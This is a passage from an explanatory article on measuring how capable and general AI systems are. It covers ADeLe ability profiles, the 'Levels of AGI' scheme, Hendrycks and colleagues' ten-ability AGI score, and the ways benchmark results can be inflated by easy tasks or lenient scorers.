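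The profiles suggest that developers' choices affect different abilities in different ways, which a single general factor would hide. Knowledge depended mostly on a model's size, while reasoning models did much better at logic, mathematics and social understanding, although the battery had only about 300 suitable items for social understanding.

The method needs harder items to measure current systems well. The strongest model in the study, OpenAI's o1 from 2024, answered 84% of the items correctly. The best models still often succeeded at level 5, so estimates of their abilities above that level are extrapolations. Reasoning models, which now lead the field, were generally harder to predict on new benchmarks. The figure for predicting success there was 0.71 for o1, compared with 0.83 for GPT-4o.

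ADeLe can also show whether a benchmark tests what its makers claim. The ADeLe Team compared the abilities that the makers of 14 benchmarks claim to measure with those the benchmarks measure according to its ratings. For each benchmark, at most 40% of the abilities that were either claimed or measured were both, and for nine benchmarks none were. A law school admission test, for example, required several abilities at once, so a low score would not show which one was missing. These percentages depend on the team's own scales and on its standard for what counts as measuring an ability.

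### Checklists of human faculties

Another approach is to compare a system with people, either overall or one faculty at a time. In 2023, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed *Levels of AGI*, which separates performance from generality. It classes a system as either narrow or general and gives it one of five levels:

| Level | Performance compared with people |
|---|---|
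| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| Competent | At least as good as the median skilled adult |
| Expert | At least as good as the top 10% of skilled adults |
| Virtuoso | At least as good as the top 1% |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone |

Morris and colleagues classified AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, as a superhuman narrow system and ChatGPT as an emerging general one. Their scheme shows that a system can be excellent without being general. But it has only two grades of generality, narrow and general, and it came without a set of tests for deciding between them.

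*A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues (2025), scores AI systems on ten broad abilities, each worth 10% of the total. The abilities come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a leading account of human intelligence. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, although GPT-5 got zero for storing new long-term memories. The ten separate scores show where a system is strong or weak, but the total hides this, as average success does. A system could reach 50% by fully having five abilities and lacking the other five, or by having half of each.

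Google DeepMind published another list of ten faculties in March 2026, including perception, reasoning and memory. *Humanitas ex machina*, an unsigned essay, objects that the list omits creativity and argues that any list based on people will hide what is distinctive about other kinds of intelligence. A dog might think human abilities are very uneven because we are bad at telling smells apart. The objection is a good one if the list is meant to describe intelligence in general, but it matters less if the question is whether a machine can do what people do.

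The ADeLe Team's more practical criticism is that these lists do not rate tasks and systems on common scales, so they cannot be used to predict whether a system will succeed at a new task. The team makes a similar point about the scales of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), on which experts assign levels to AI systems. Experts can consider abilities that no benchmark covers, but their judgments are harder to check against results.

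### What can still inflate the results?

Adding easy tasks raises an ordinary average but has much less effect on capability curves, ADeLe profiles or Epoch's index, because all three take account of difficulty. This protection fails if a task is easier than its rating suggests. For example, a game that looks complicated might have a high rating even though pressing one button repeatedly wins it. Checklists are more vulnerable to easy tasks, since a system can get full marks for a faculty if the test of that faculty is too easy.

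None of the methods corrects for a scorer that accepts wrong answers. Suppose the steady system fails every task above level 5, but the scorer passes 38% of its answers at each of those levels. The system's measured capability rises from 5 to 6.9 and its spread from 0 to 2.4, so it looks more capable and less general than it is. A null agent could reveal the fault by passing some of the hard tasks.

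ADeLe accounts for guessing when it predicts success, and its scale for unusual items is meant to account for practice on similar ones. But GPT-4o rates how unusual an item is from the text alone, so the rating cannot reflect whether a developer trained a model on thousands of private problems of the same kind.

The choice of tasks affects every method. If the tests contain no pictures, the patchy system from the beginning of this section completes every task and looks perfectly general. ADeLe's first version has this limitation because all its items are text. It also has no scale for navigation and few items that require an agent to act over many steps. Adding these would give a broader measure of generality, but people would still have to decide which kinds of task to include and what makes one harder than another.
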